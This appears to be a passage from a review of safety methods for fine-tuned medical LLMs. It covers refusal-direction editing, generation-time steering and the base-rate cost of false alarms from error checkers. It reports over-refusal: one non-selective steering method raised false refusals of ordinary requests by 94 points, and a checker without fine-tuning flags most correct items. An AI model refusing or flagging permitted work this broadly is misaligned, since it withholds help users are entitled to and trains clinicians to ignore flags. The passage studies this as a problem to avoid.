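Developers have worked much harder on restoring models' refusals than on preserving their doubt about the records. One approach is to include safety examples in the fine-tuning data, as Aloe's developers did. However, preference data meant to protect small models made one of them refuse less. Two methods from 2026 avoid retraining.

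Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, edit the fine-tuned model's parameters directly. They compute the original model's refusal direction, much as Du and colleagues did, and add it back to one layer of the fine-tuned model. If *h* is the output of an edited component before the change, the new output is

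*h* + α (*r* · Π*h*) *r*

Here *r* is the refusal direction, α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of *h* that is most active on harmful requests. The edit pushes the model towards refusing when its activity resembles its response to a harmful request, and barely changes the model otherwise.

The table shows the share of harmful requests in each model's own field that it answered before and after the edit.

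| Fine-tuned model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

False refusals of ordinary requests rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. Other methods were much less selective. One, which adds a refusal direction to the model's activations on every request, raised false refusals by an average of 94 points.

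*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) adjusts a model's activity as it writes, without changing its parameters. The method generates the start of an answer, estimates whether the answer is likely to become unsafe and, if so, uses a second model to steer the next 50 tokens. It reduced the share of a coding model's answers that contained insecure code from 18% to 14%. The medical model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, refused 99% of unsafe requests both with and without the method, so the test shows that the method didn't make the model less safe, but not that it can make an unsafe model safer.

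Neither team measured whether its method changed how often a model accepts a false document. There is little reason to expect an effect, because both methods respond to signs of a harmful request and a false note rarely contains any. MedGemma 1.5 refused nearly every unsafe request in this test, but in Restrepo and colleagues' experiment it misclassified most X-rays when the accompanying clinical text was wrong.

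A similar edit could in principle use a direction that separates false statements from true ones. It would also need testing on true notes, since the least selective refusal methods show how easily a general push towards caution becomes excessive.

### The cost of false alarms

A checker that doubts too much can be as unhelpful as one that doubts too little. The share of its flags that are right depends on how common errors are:

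correct flags = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of items that are wrong, *s* is the share of wrong items flagged, and *f* is the share of correct items flagged. The table applies this to the three checkers that Cheng and colleagues compared. In their test half of the pairs were inconsistent, and the last two columns show what would happen if errors were rarer and the checkers performed equally well.

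| Checker | Wrong items flagged | Correct items flagged | Correct flags, half wrong | Correct flags, 5% wrong | Correct flags, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 97.7% | 0.6% | 99% | 90% | 62% |
| Keyword rules | 85.5% | 24.4% | 78% | 16% | 3% |
| Same model without fine-tuning | 85.5% | 80.2% | 52% | 5% | 1% |

The keyword rules and the model without fine-tuning both accept 14.5% of wrong items, but the model raises more than three times as many false alarms. If 1% of items were wrong, about 99 of every 100 flags from the model would be false. Error rates that low are realistic for single sentences, even though a large share of whole notes contain an error. Flagging whole notes would raise fewer false alarms, but the clinician would have to search each flagged note for the error.

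Clinicians who see mostly false alarms are likely to start dismissing flags without reading them and to sign notes that still contain real errors. None of these detection studies measured how clinicians respond to flags. Cheng and colleagues propose that radiologists judge whether the flags identify real errors, and that a later study measure whether seeing the flags leads clinicians to correct more reports.
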